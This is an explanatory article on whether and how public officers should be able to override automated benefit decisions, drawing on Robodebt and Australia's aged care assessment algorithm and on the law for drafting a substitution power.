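# Officer override of automated benefit decisions: substitution, accuracy and the protection of favourable decisions

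## Automated benefit decisions and the officer's power to replace them

An automated benefit decision is a decision about a person's pension, care funding, disability support or other public benefit in which software determines the outcome, using fixed rules or a statistical model. Governments adopt such systems for speed and consistency, but that speed also means one design fault can produce a very large number of wrong decisions, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, warns.

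Officer override occurs when a front-line official or contracted assessor sets aside an automated result in one person's case. Any legally effective decision the officer then makes in its place is a substituted decision. Whether officers should have this power is disputed in Australia. Since November 2025, software called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) has set older people's home care funding, and the assessors who interview them cannot change its result. In October 2026 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, recommended a law to let assessors change it, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

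### How software comes to decide

An automated decision starts with data from the claimant, who fills in a form or answers an assessor's questions, and from other agencies, such as a tax office that passes on a year's earnings. The software applies its rules or model to the data and produces an outcome, such as a rate of payment, a level of care, a place in a queue or a refusal. The agency issues that outcome, which determines what the person receives until someone with the authority to change it does so.

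Much government software only assists officials, by recommending a decision, summarising a file, providing commentary on the law or matching one database against another. A computer that itself makes an administrative decision under an Act needs legislative authority. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for agencies that want the office to draft legislation, requires that authority to be express. It also requires the law to nominate someone, by position or title, who bears ultimate responsibility. The usual provision treats the computer's decision as that person's own. The nominee is typically a minister, a departmental secretary or a chief executive, who will almost never have seen the case.

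In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 (*Use of computers*) lets a computer make benefit decisions that fall to the Secretary of State, provided that an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. In Australia, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, cited in Services Australia's *Social Security Guide*, allows the departmental Secretary to arrange for computer programs to make decisions about social security payments.

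Agencies do not always describe their systems consistently. The legal charity JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) records the British benefits department's position that it automates processing steps but makes no automated decisions. In Australia, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) lists funding levels for ongoing home support among its automated decisions. But internal notes in the department's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describe human delegates as making those decisions, using a method the rules prescribe. One can resolve most of these inconsistencies by asking whether the official could lawfully have reached a different outcome on the same facts. If not, the software makes the decision, even if an official signs the letter.

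### Formulas, classifications and scores

How much room there is for an officer to improve on the software depends on what the software does.

A payment formula calculates an amount from facts. For example, a benefit might pay $400 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $150. Someone who earns $350 is $200 over the limit, so they lose $100 and receive $300. If the earnings figure is correct and the code matches the law, an officer has nothing left to judge.

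A rules-based needs classification sorts people into levels. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* explains that in Australian aged care, an assessor enters information about a person's mobility, cognition and daily living, and software converts the answers into scores and applies rules to assign the person a level. Somebody had to choose how much each answer counts towards "need". Experts estimated the level of support that different answers implied, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, and there is no public evidence that anyone checked those estimates against the care people turned out to require. An error of one level changes a person's funding by roughly 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year.

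A statistical score estimates something about one person from data about others. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities, has used such estimates. iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"* (2023) described how the scheme's software produced a "typical support package" based on a person's age, disability and level of function, along with the average requirements of people in the same categories. The agency could modify the package, and a human delegate had to approve the plan.

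### Four acts that people call an override

Public argument about "human override" tends to run together four acts, which different people perform with different legal effects.

Input correction means changing the data and running the software again. An officer may correct the data, or a claimant may supply a missing fact, but the software still makes the decision. Before the agency issues a decision, this is ordinary casework. Afterwards, the agency will usually need authority to reopen the case, because a recalculated figure does not by itself cancel a decision that already has legal effect.

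An officer overrides a recommendation when the software proposes an outcome and the officer, using delegated power (power that a minister or secretary has formally passed down), decides otherwise. The proposal never had legal force, so the officer's decision is the first and only one. The NDIS sign-off worked this way. For such systems, the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises expressly notifying the decision-maker that the final decision is a matter for their own judgement.

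Substituting a decision requires more, because the automated decision is already in force and the person may be living on the money. The officer sets that decision aside and makes a new one that determines the person's entitlement. Even when the automated decision is wrong, an officer can replace it only if the law gives that officer the power. In Australian aged care, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Guide to Aged Care Law*, the System Governor, the statutory office responsible for the automation, can override an incorrect automated decision, but the assessor who visited the older person at home cannot.

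Merits review normally begins when the person affected asks for it. A second decision-maker inside the agency, or an outside tribunal, considers the case afresh and may replace the decision. An ombudsman, by contrast, can only recommend a change, and a court considers whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one available. Reviewers ordinarily apply the same law as the original decision-maker, so if the law makes an algorithm the only permitted method, a reviewer can correct the answers entered into it but may have no power to depart from its result.

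### Four kinds of error

Which of these acts will help depends on what has gone wrong.

The simplest case is wrong data, such as an income figure that belongs to someone else or a form that carries over last year's address and household. The Commonwealth Ombudsman singles out fields that a system fills in from older records, because an error there can enter the decision without any officer examining it. The proper remedy is to correct the data. If an officer substitutes a better decision but leaves the false entry on file, the software will repeat the mistake at the next run.

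In other cases the data are correct but the code misstates the law. A recent example is Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that monitors whether jobseekers meet the conditions of their payments. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* reports the Ombudsman's finding that agencies had unlawfully cancelled income support under section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act. The cancellations were automatic and took no account of the jobseeker's circumstances, according to International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* (2025). The title of the Ombudsman's investigation, "When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't", describes the cause. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025) reports 964 cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024. Running the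 software again would have produced the same cancellations. A human decision-maker can correct such an error for one person, but the agency still has to fix the code and review the cases of people who never complained.

A lawful, correctly coded rule can also miss something about the person. Suppose a woman with epilepsy can wash, cook and walk unaided on all but a few days a year, and on those days cannot safely be alone. Software that scores her usual ability will give her a low level, as its rules direct. Only someone with a discretion, meaning a lawful choice between outcomes, can take those few days into account. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel notes that parliamentary committees check whether systems "fetter" a discretion by applying fixed criteria inflexibly where the law calls for a decision on the merits of each case. *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* raises the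 same concern about British benefits, where a lack of human oversight could make a decision unlawful.

The remaining error is a poor prediction, which even a model that is accurate on average can make about an individual claimant. For example, two men may have the same age, diagnosis and measured function, but one has a wife who provides night care while the other lives alone. If the model has no field for night care, both get the same typical package. An officer can see the difference but may misjudge how much it matters, so replacing a poor prediction, unlike correcting a misread statute, does not guarantee a better answer.

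| Error | Input correction | Overriding a recommendation | Substituting a decision | Merits review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | Yes | This time only, unless someone also fixes the record | This time only, unless someone also fixes the record | Yes, if the reviewer has the true facts |
| Wrongly coded law | No | Yes, case by case | Yes, case by case | Yes, case by case |
| Correct rule that misses this person's circumstances | No | Yes, if the law leaves the officer a choice | Yes, if the power extends to such cases | Only if the law leaves the reviewer a choice |
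| Poor prediction | No | Yes | Yes, if the power extends to such cases | Yes, unless the law makes the score binding |

Correcting the inputs fixes only the problem in one row of the table, and it is often the only step a front-line officer can take. An officer who is sure that the level is wrong, but can change only the answers, may be tempted to alter a true answer until the software gives the level that seems right. The result may be fairer to the claimant, but it creates a false record and hides from the agency that its rules have failed.

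### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name of an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services divided a person's yearly income from tax data by 26 and compared this average with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Where the figures differed, the system automatically raised a debt, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* describes. Under the imaginary benefit above, this method can produce a false debt. Suppose a student works for ten fortnights at $1,300 each, then studies for sixteen fortnights, during which she earns nothing, truthfully reports no income and draws the full $400 a fortnight. Her $13,000 for the year averages $500 a fortnight, which would entitle her to only $225. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $175 for each of the sixteen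 fortnights, or $2,800 that she does not owe. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings through the year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students.

The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's prudential regulator, but the government continued it for three more years. A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's description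 of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, said Robodebt differed from the NDIS because it had automated the whole cycle from data-matching to the debt notice, with no delegate's signature in between. That contrast is why the scheme comes up in nearly every Australian argument about officers' powers. It is weaker evidence for override than its fame suggests, because an officer free to cancel debts could have spared the people whose files were reviewed, while the averaging continued for everyone else.

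The Commission also called for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, a proposal the Attorney-General's Department took up in its consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government*. By July 2026 the government had given the Attorney-General the task of developing the framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. A 2026 bill on the NDIS would let computers make "evaluative determinations", a term that covers the exercise of discretion. Software would then exercise the kind of judgement that has until now been the main reason for keeping an officer in the process. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review.

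### What a power to substitute has to secure

An officer who replaces an automated decision must have the legal power to do so, so that the new decision binds the agency and the claimant can rely on it. Officers' substituted decisions must also be at least as accurate as the automated decisions they replace. This has to be judged over many cases, because one successful correction doesn't show how accurate officers are overall.

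The last requirement protects people who have received a favourable automated decision, which is one that grants, raises, continues or speeds up a benefit. An unfavourable decision does the opposite. An officer must not replace a favourable decision with an unfavourable one without clear grounds, meaning specific, recorded reasons, supported by evidence, that are strong enough to justify taking away what the person already has.

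## Deciding whether officers need an override: the Australian aged care assessment tool

These safeguards are worth building only if officers need the power to override. Australian aged care is the best current case for working out whether they do, because assessors could once change the IAT's result, the government removed that power on a known date, and officials recorded their reasons at the time.

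### From the interview to a funding level

Support at Home, the programme that has paid for ongoing home care since November 2025, has eight funding levels, worth from $10,731 to $78,106 a year according to Hindustan Times. Anyone who wants this funding must first get an assessment. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for one, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system*.

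The assessor, who works for an organisation under contract to the department, interviews the older person and records the answers in the IAT. The questions cover physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. The IAT also contains 11 validated instruments, which are questionnaires or physical tests that researchers have checked against the condition they are meant to measure. The assessor uses an instrument only if the person meets its criteria, and would normally skip the incontinence scales for someone who reports no trouble with continence.

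The software then works through the answers in three layers. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a bundle of emails, briefing notes and talking points released under freedom of information law, outlines them. The function layer covers what the person can and cannot do. The met-need layer covers how well the help they already have meets those needs. The last layer covers "compounding factors", which make someone's care more complicated than that of other people with similar function and support.

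For example, two men may both need help to shower and climb stairs, so they rate the same on the function layer. One has a wife who helps him every morning and the other has nobody, so they differ on the met-need layer. If the man who lives alone also has early dementia, and the software counts dementia as a compounding factor, the gap between them grows.

The tool produces a funding level, a place in the Commonwealth Home Support Programme (which provides more basic help), or a finding that the person is ineligible for ongoing home support. A separate algorithm gives each Support at Home applicant a priority category, which affects how long they wait for funding. An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to decide, then approves access to services under section 65 of the Aged Care Act and a classification level under section 78. The delegate must determine the level using the method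 that the Aged Care Rules prescribe.

The IAT is only partly a rules-based algorithm, although the audit office calls it one. In October 2025 a departmental official wrote that the Rules set out the function and met-need layers but do not specify the regression equations behind the compounding factors. These equations estimate, from data on many people, how much each factor adds. So the IAT can both miss a person's circumstances and make a poor prediction.

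### The change of 1 November 2025

On 31 October 2025, the day before the new Act took effect, the department issued version 8.1 of its assessment manual and officials telephoned the assessment organisations to explain it. From then on, assessors could override the IAT's outcome only to recommend a short-term pathway (restorative care, end-of-life care or transition care) or residential care. They could use an override to recommend permanent residential care only if they were not also recommending ongoing home support. For ongoing home support, they had to accept the level the software gave.

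The override button stayed in the software, but an assessor who used it had to enter a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and address any misuse through the organisations' contracts, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. According to the prepared answers, assessors could not override the result for First Nations people but should consider the culturally appropriate instruments within the IAT.

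Officials described this as a clarification. They also told the organisations that the permitted circumstances were "now limited", and prepared a response for anyone who complained that the department was removing assessors' clinical judgement. The talking points call the algorithm's result a "recommendation", but nobody is free to reject it. By the test in the previous section (could the official lawfully have reached a different outcome on the same facts?), the software makes this decision.

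The department's stated reason was that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which sets the criteria for each level, does not allow anyone to recommend or approve an ongoing level different from the IAT's. If that reading is correct, assessors cannot currently depart from the IAT's ongoing level, but whether they should be able to remains open because the government wrote the Rules and can change them. Relying on the Rules is also awkward because a delegate must follow the prescribed method, yet the equations are missing and nobody could calculate a full result from the text alone.

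### What the 2023 trial tested

Officials expected assessors to ask how anyone knew the algorithm would get the right answer. Their prepared reply was that it drew on data from over 22,000 assessments. They also promised to monitor it.

Those assessments came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023, during which assessors completed 22,002 of them. The trial's main purpose was to collect a large sample of data so the department could refine its classification system. A firm called Taylor Fry then reviewed the data for the department. It checked whether the data were complete, whether the instruments measured what they were meant to measure and gave the same result on repeated use, and whether the sample over-represented people with unusually high or low needs. It did not review the modelling that turned the data into funding levels.

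They had little data on some of the instruments. Fewer than 3 per cent of the assessments included the two incontinence scales or the Geriatric Depression Scale, probably because few people met the criteria for them. In a sample of 22,002, that is at most about 660 people for each scale. Very few people took the cognition tests, including the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important the tests were. This is a concern because the department's later answer about First Nations people relies on culturally appropriate instruments to do what an override might have done.

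Taylor Fry's reviewers mainly considered whether the data were fit for building a classification system that would run alongside human funding assessments in 2024–25. They thought it prudent for such a system to run for a period without directly affecting anyone's funding. They understood that the department would test the system substantially before implementation and use the results to help decide how much final responsibility a human should keep. They wrote that whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker was outside their scope, so the review cannot support removing the override.

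The department has evidence beyond the trial. It told the Ombudsman that more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm, according to EconoTimes. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Aged Care Guide reports that it emerged at a Senate estimates hearing that the algorithm had never been trialled before the rollout. These accounts are compatible. Assessors tried out the questions on a very large number of people, and the department used the answers to build and adjust the algorithm, which is different from checking whether the finished algorithm gives people the right level of funding.

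Critics, including Hindustan Times, have also argued that the instruments' error rates compound when the software combines them. If 11 instruments were each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right in only about 57 per cent of cases. That figure overstates the problem because few people take all 11 and, when software adds up scores, an error upwards can cancel an error downwards. The same article also says the algorithm may systematically award less than experts would, particularly for people with cognitive, safety or complex care needs. This possibility is more worrying because errors in one direction do not cancel.

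The most direct evidence on whether assessors' overrides improved decisions would come from the period before November 2025, when assessors could still change an ongoing level. If the department recorded those overrides and the reasons for them, independent clinicians could review a sample and judge whether the assessor or the software had come closer to the right level.

### Review figures and the missing error rate

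In the meantime, an older person or their registered supporter can ask the department in writing to reconsider a classification within 28 days of receiving the notice. By April 2026 about 800 people had done so under the new system, Hindustan Times reported, and the Older Persons Advocacy Network had seen a 50 per cent rise in requests for information and advocacy. The independent MP Monique Ryan had already asked the minister in Parliament in February whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'", according to Egan (2026) in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*.

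By mid-2026 the reported number of review requests had reached 989, against 170 in 2024–25, and the department had finalised 606. Aged Care Guide gives these outcomes:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 |
| Varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Total of these outcomes | 541 |

The outcomes add up to 541, so 65 of the 606 finalised requests have no reported outcome. They may belong to a category that the press did not report, or one of the numbers may be wrong. The figures come from the press rather than a departmental table, so they are best treated as approximate.

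The review figures give very different rates depending on the denominator, and none of these rates measures the share of older people who got the wrong level. Reviewers changed 132 decisions, which is 59 per cent of the 224 they either affirmed or changed and 22 per cent of the 606 finalised requests. If the department carries out about 200,000 assessments a year, as it did in 2024–25, those 132 decisions are less than 0.1 per cent of a year's assessments.

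People who ask for a review are not a random sample of those assessed. Suppose the software assesses 1,000 people and places 100 too low and 100 too high, so it is wrong in 20 per cent of cases. Thirty of the people placed too low ask for a review, as do ten whose level was correct. Nobody placed too high asks. A perfect reviewer would change 30 of the 40 decisions, or 75 per cent, but would see none of the cases in which the level was too high. The other 70 people placed too low do not ask, perhaps because they are too ill, do not know they can, or cannot tell from the notice what went wrong.

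It is also unclear what the reviewers corrected. If the law binds a reviewer to the IAT's method, an affirmed decision may mean only that the assessor entered the answers correctly, and a varied decision may mean that someone fixed a wrong answer and ran the software again. In either case, we would not know whether the method suits the person. Reviewers did change a fair number of results, which is a good reason to measure the error rate using cases that reviewers pick at random.

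### The Ombudsman's findings and their limits

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, started his investigation in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) pointed out that he was examining complaints about the IAT but not the algorithm itself, which critics thought close to absurd. The human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed the investigation in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review.

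Anderson published his report, which makes ten recommendations, on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and that assessors had no legal authority to replace the system's decisions, even when they judged a result clinically inappropriate. Orange City Life reports that he also thought officials had not understood important parts of their own legal framework, and perhaps still do not. This weakens the department's appeal to section 81-10. Its officials may have read the section correctly, but on Anderson's account they did not understand the system they were creating when they wrote it.

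Several of the findings are about explanation. Anderson said that the published information did not show how an assessor's answers turn into a result, and he called the IAT a "technological black box". A year earlier, a departmental official had written in an email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that outside experts could scrutinise it. Both could be right, because people who have the equations can understand an algorithm that is opaque to everyone else. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, one on explanation, review and public access to algorithms, and the other on a body to audit automated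 decisions.

The ombudsman also found that the department had not enforced the quality-control terms of assessment providers' contracts or checked whether all the assessors who collect the data held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*, a French account of the report, adds that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults.

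The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports Anderson as saying that many of the outcomes were inappropriate, but this presumably rests on the complaints he saw, which have the same selection problem as the reviews. SocialMag describes one complaint, in which a family said that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs. A case like that shows the harm a bad classification can do, but not how common bad classifications are. Anderson called for an independent clinical evaluation because of the weaknesses he had found in the system's design, oversight and law.

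Anderson recommended legislation to let assessment delegates substitute a decision. EconoTimes reports that they could do so where the outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The press accounts mention no requirement that substituted decisions be at least as accurate as the automated ones, and no rule that stops officers from replacing a favourable decision with a less favourable one.

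A delegate could hardly argue that cutting an older person's funding was in that person's best interests, except perhaps in an unusual case where the services were doing harm. But a level can be clinically inappropriate because it is too high, and since either condition is enough, a delegate could reduce someone's care on that ground alone. People have mostly argued for the power as a way to raise low results, but it would also let officers lower high ones unless the legislation provides otherwise.

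### The case for consistency

Apart from the wording of section 81-10, the department had a serious reason to want assessors out of the funding decision. It says it wants people with similar characteristics and functional needs to get the same funding. But it has awarded $1.5 billion in five-year contracts to the organisations that carry out assessments, and assessors in different organisations will not all judge alike. If two widows had the same health, housing and lack of help, a generous assessor might raise one from level 4 to level 5 while a strict assessor left the other at level 4. The first would get at least $5,300 a year more, even though their needs were the same.

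An override could also be expensive. On 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. If officers raised one in ten existing packages by a single level, 39,000 people would each receive roughly $5,300 to $20,000 more a year, at a total cost of between $207 million and $780 million a year. With a fixed budget, that money would not be available for people in the queue, who have no assessor arguing for them at that moment. An assessor who has just spent two hours with one person at home is badly placed to weigh the effect on those still waiting.

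It is less clear how tight the budget is in practice. The same article reports the MP Rebekha Sharkie's claim that the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, attributed the underspending to providers' limited capacity. If he is right, assigning people a higher level would not always have got them more care. But it would also mean that a lack of money wasn't what stopped people from getting help that year, which would weaken the budget argument against override.

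A bigger weakness in the consistency argument is that the software cannot make assessors' answers consistent. Two assessors may disagree about whether a woman who can wash herself on good days "needs help" with washing, and the algorithm will then assign her different funding depending on whose answer it receives. Removing the override did not address this. Checking assessors' qualifications and enforcing the quality-control terms would have helped, but Anderson found that the department had done neither.

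A tool can be consistent and still wrong, as it would be if it placed everyone one level too low. But once somebody finds such an error, the department can correct it for everybody at once, whereas errors made by hundreds of assessors in separate overrides are hard to find and harder to undo. This is a good argument for limiting override and recording every use of it. It's a weaker argument for a total ban, because the department would lose one of its best sources of information about where the tool fails.

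### Escalation, exceptional circumstances and full override

The responsible ministers, Mark Butler and Sam Rae, conceded after the Ombudsman's report that "the assessment system isn't always getting it right". They had already offered two alternatives to a full override.

The escalation pathway dates from July 2026. An assessor who thinks a result is wrong can refer the case to the department, which decides what to do. EconoTimes describes it as a process for complex cases, narrower than the Ombudsman proposed. UA.News reports that Anderson doubted it was sufficient. On 16 October, according to SocialMag, the government also announced a new, strengthened review of certain decisions. This appears to be the route for exceptional circumstances that the government expects to open in January 2027. Anderson welcomed the review but still asked for changes to the law.

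A full override would let a delegate change the level or priority at the time of the assessment. A Senate committee examining Support at Home supported this in November 2026. HeadTopics reports that the committee's interim report made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to permit human intervention at the point of assessment. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) also says the committee recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms. A bill from the opposition senator Anne Ruston has the same aim.

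With a full override, a delegate who saw that someone like the mother with the neurological disease was getting worse could move her up the queue the same day. Under escalation, the assessor would refer her case to the department, whose decision might take days or months depending on how many other cases were waiting. The exceptional-circumstances route might not help her at all. Progressive illness is common among people who need aged care, so a reviewer might well find that the result was wrong but her circumstances were not exceptional. A test for exceptional circumstances is therefore poorly suited to correcting an error that the software makes often.

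A central team could deal well with a few hundred difficult cases, but it would need to be much larger to be the usual remedy for disputed assessments. If assessors disputed 5 per cent of 200,000 assessments a year, the department would receive 10,000 referrals, or about 40 every working day. By mid-2026 it had finalised 606 reviews.

Central decisions have real advantages. A small team can apply one standard, which preserves most of the consistency that the department cares about. It also sees all the disputed cases together, so it is more likely to notice a recurring fault than a delegate in one organisation, who sees only their own cases. The committee speaks of "clinicians" holding the override power, but if the department cannot say whether every assessor has the required clinical qualifications, it cannot assume that everyone with the power is exercising clinical judgement. Whichever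 option the government chooses, it should check those qualifications before granting the power.

### When to override and when to repair the rule

Override and repair suit different errors, although agencies often treat them as competing options. An agency can decide which it needs by asking the following questions about a sample of results that officers or claimants believe are wrong.

1. Are the recorded facts correct? If they are not, someone should correct them and run the software again. No override is necessary.
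2. Would everyone with the same recorded facts get the same wrong result? If so, the agency should repair the rule and reopen the earlier cases.
3. Does the result look wrong because of something that the officer can see and the software cannot take into account? If this is common, the agency should add a question to the assessment. If it is rare, or varies too much from person to person for any question to capture it, an officer needs an override.
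4. Does the officer know enough to do better than the software? An officer with the same information and no relevant training will mostly add noise.
5. Can the person safely wait for the repair? If not, officers need an override in the meantime, even for an error that properly belongs to the rule.

The IAT is suspected of systematically giving people with cognitive impairment less than experts would. If it does, the algorithm should be repaired. Relying on assessors to make up the difference would help only the people whose assessors happened to notice, and the rest would stay underfunded. An override is needed for cases like the woman with epilepsy from the previous section, who is in danger on only a few days a year. A designer could add a question about seizures, but there will always be people with other unusual patterns, and someone has to be able to depart from the score for them.

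The case of the mother with the neurological disease falls under the last question. If the priority algorithm gives too little weight to how fast a disease progresses, it does so for everyone in her position, and the department should change it. But the independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms is not due until the first half of 2027, and any change would come later still, which may be too late for her.

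On the present evidence, there is a good case for giving suitably qualified delegates a limited power to substitute ongoing home support decisions now. Some people's needs will fall outside any scoring system, and the existing routes are too narrow or too slow for them. This case holds even if the IAT is accurate overall, and nobody has shown that it isn't. The reasons delegates record should go to the people who maintain the algorithm. If 300 delegates in one year all write that the tool does not account for how quickly a disease is progressing, the department needs to fix the relevant rule.

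## Drafting the power to substitute a decision

When the Senate debated aged care overrides in July 2026, the independent senator David Pocock described a woman in her seventies whom he called Donna. She had been getting lost in her own neighbourhood, was not eating and could not look after a wound, and she ended up in Canberra Hospital. The IAT gave her level 1, the lowest, which pays for less than two hours of care a week, according to Hansard's *Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill* (2026). She stayed in hospital because it could not discharge her with that little care.

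Pocock did not describe the answers Donna's assessor entered, so a recording mistake could explain the result. If the answers were right but a delegate who read the file thought Donna needed something like level 5, the delegate could act only if the law allowed them both to undo a decision already in force and to choose a level other than the one the prescribed method produces.

### Undoing a decision that is in force

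Unless a statute treats a computer's output as an official's decision, the output may have no legal force. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Australian tax office sent a man a template-generated letter that seemed to waive the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, but two of the three appeal judges held that no official had gone through the mental process of deciding, so he had no decision to rely on. Provisions on computer decisions protect claimants from that outcome. They also make Donna's level 1 a real decision, which stands until someone with authority replaces it.

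The official who made a decision does not automatically have the authority to replace it. Under a doctrine called *functus officio* (Latin for "having performed the office"), a power to decide may end once the official has used it and told the person the result. In the English case *Re 56 Denton Road* (1953), the War Damage Commission told the owner of a bombed house how it had classified the damage for compensation, then changed its mind. The court held that once a body has decided a question affecting someone's rights and told them the decision, it cannot change that decision without express statutory power or the person's consent. Donna would no doubt consent to level 5, but an Australian official cannot acquire a statutory power by consent.

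The doctrine does not always prevent an official from changing a decision. In *Rootkin v Kent County Council* (1981), a council had agreed to pay a girl's bus fares because it thought she lived more than three miles from school. It measured the route again, found that she lived closer, and stopped paying. The Court of Appeal allowed this because paying the fares was discretionary and the council had not determined a right. In Australia, the Acts Interpretation Act 1901 presumes that an official can use a statutory power more than once, unless the particular Act shows a contrary intention. But the Aged Care Act has its own provisions for reassessing people, revoking approvals and reviewing decisions, and a court could well infer that Parliament meant them to be the only ways to change a decision.

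An Australian agency may also decide again if its original decision contained a legal error so serious that it was never a valid decision. In *Minister for Immigration v Bhardwaj* (2002), a tribunal overlooked a student's message that he was too ill to attend and ruled against him in his absence. It then heard him and ruled in his favour, and the High Court upheld the later decision. This exception might help someone whose payment stopped because of unlawful code. It would not help Donna if the software applied the rules as written, and officers most want an override in cases like hers.

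### When the software's output is the legal test

Suppose a law pays a sickness benefit to anyone whose temperature reads above 38 degrees on a specified thermometer. A doctor may know that the thermometer reads low and be certain that her patient has a fever. She still cannot approve the payment, because the law treats the reading as the test of entitlement rather than as evidence of fever. An official who reopened the case would have to apply the same test and refuse again.

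The department reads section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules in this way. Senator Paul Scarr objected, in *Senate Speech*, that the assessors' guide cites the section as authority for the ban on overrides although the section does not mention overriding. His point has some political force, since a senator who looked through the Rules for a ban would not have found one, but it gives Donna little legal help. If the Rules give a complete list of the criteria for each level, they exclude every other ground without mentioning it.

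A substitution clause has to let the delegate set the automated decision aside and make a new one without having to follow the prescribed method. Many existing clauses let her set the decision aside but do not free her from that method.

### Who may substitute, and which decisions

The federal Office of Parliamentary Counsel, in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), expected a law on automated decisions to give a power of substitution to whoever arranges for the system, usually a minister or agency head. This favours a single standard, but the head of a department will not find out that Donna has stopped eating unless somebody refers the case to them.

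The law can let officers closer to claimants substitute decisions by making that power delegable. OPC advised that the power to arrange for the use of an automated system should often not be delegable, or should be delegable only to senior officials, which makes sense for a decision to automate a whole programme. A drafter should keep that power separate from the power to correct one person's result, so that the same restrictions on delegation do not apply to corrections.

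Giving the power to assessors would give it to the people who have met the claimant. In aged care, though, a delegate makes the legal decision. If a clause let assessors record a different outcome but still required the delegate to classify people by the prescribed method, the delegate might have to ignore what the assessor recorded. The clause therefore has to change the decision-maker's duties, whoever holds the power.

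The clause also needs to list the decisions it covers. Donna's assessment leads to decisions on her access to services, her level of funding and her priority. A power over "classification" alone would let a delegate raise her to level 5 but not correct her priority. If the power also covered priority but not access, it would not help someone the software had found ineligible.

### The finding that permits a substitution

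Which errors an officer can correct depends mainly on the finding the officer must make before substituting a decision. The phrase "correct or preferable", which OPC used in 2025, comes from Australian merits review. A decision is "correct" when the law allows only one answer, and "preferable" when it is the best of several lawful answers.

| Finding | What it lets in | What it shuts out | Would it help Donna? |
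|---|---|---|---|
| The decision is incorrect | Wrong data, or code that departs from the law | A result that follows the rules but does not suit the person | Only if an answer or the code was wrong |
| The decision is not the correct or preferable one | The same errors, plus a poor choice between lawful outcomes | A result that follows the rules, if the law allows no other | Only if the clause also frees the delegate from the prescribed method |
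| The decision is clinically inappropriate | A level too low or too high for the person's health and function | Non-clinical facts, such as a daughter who is about to move away | Yes, on the hospital's view of her |
| The decision is not in the person's best interests | Almost anything that would leave the person better off | Nearly all reductions | Yes |
| None: the officer uses professional judgement | Everything | Nothing | Yes, if this officer agrees |

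"Incorrect" causes the most trouble, although it looks like the safest word. A delegate who thinks level 1 is absurd for Donna will call it incorrect, and a lawyer will reply that the Rules define the correct level and the software calculated it properly.

Almost anyone who needs home care would be better off with more of it, so a "best interests" test barely distinguishes Donna from someone whose level of care already suits them. The test works better if the delegate must also compare the person with others at the proposed level. "Clinically inappropriate" is more specific, but someone has to decide whether loneliness or a husband's exhaustion counts as clinical.

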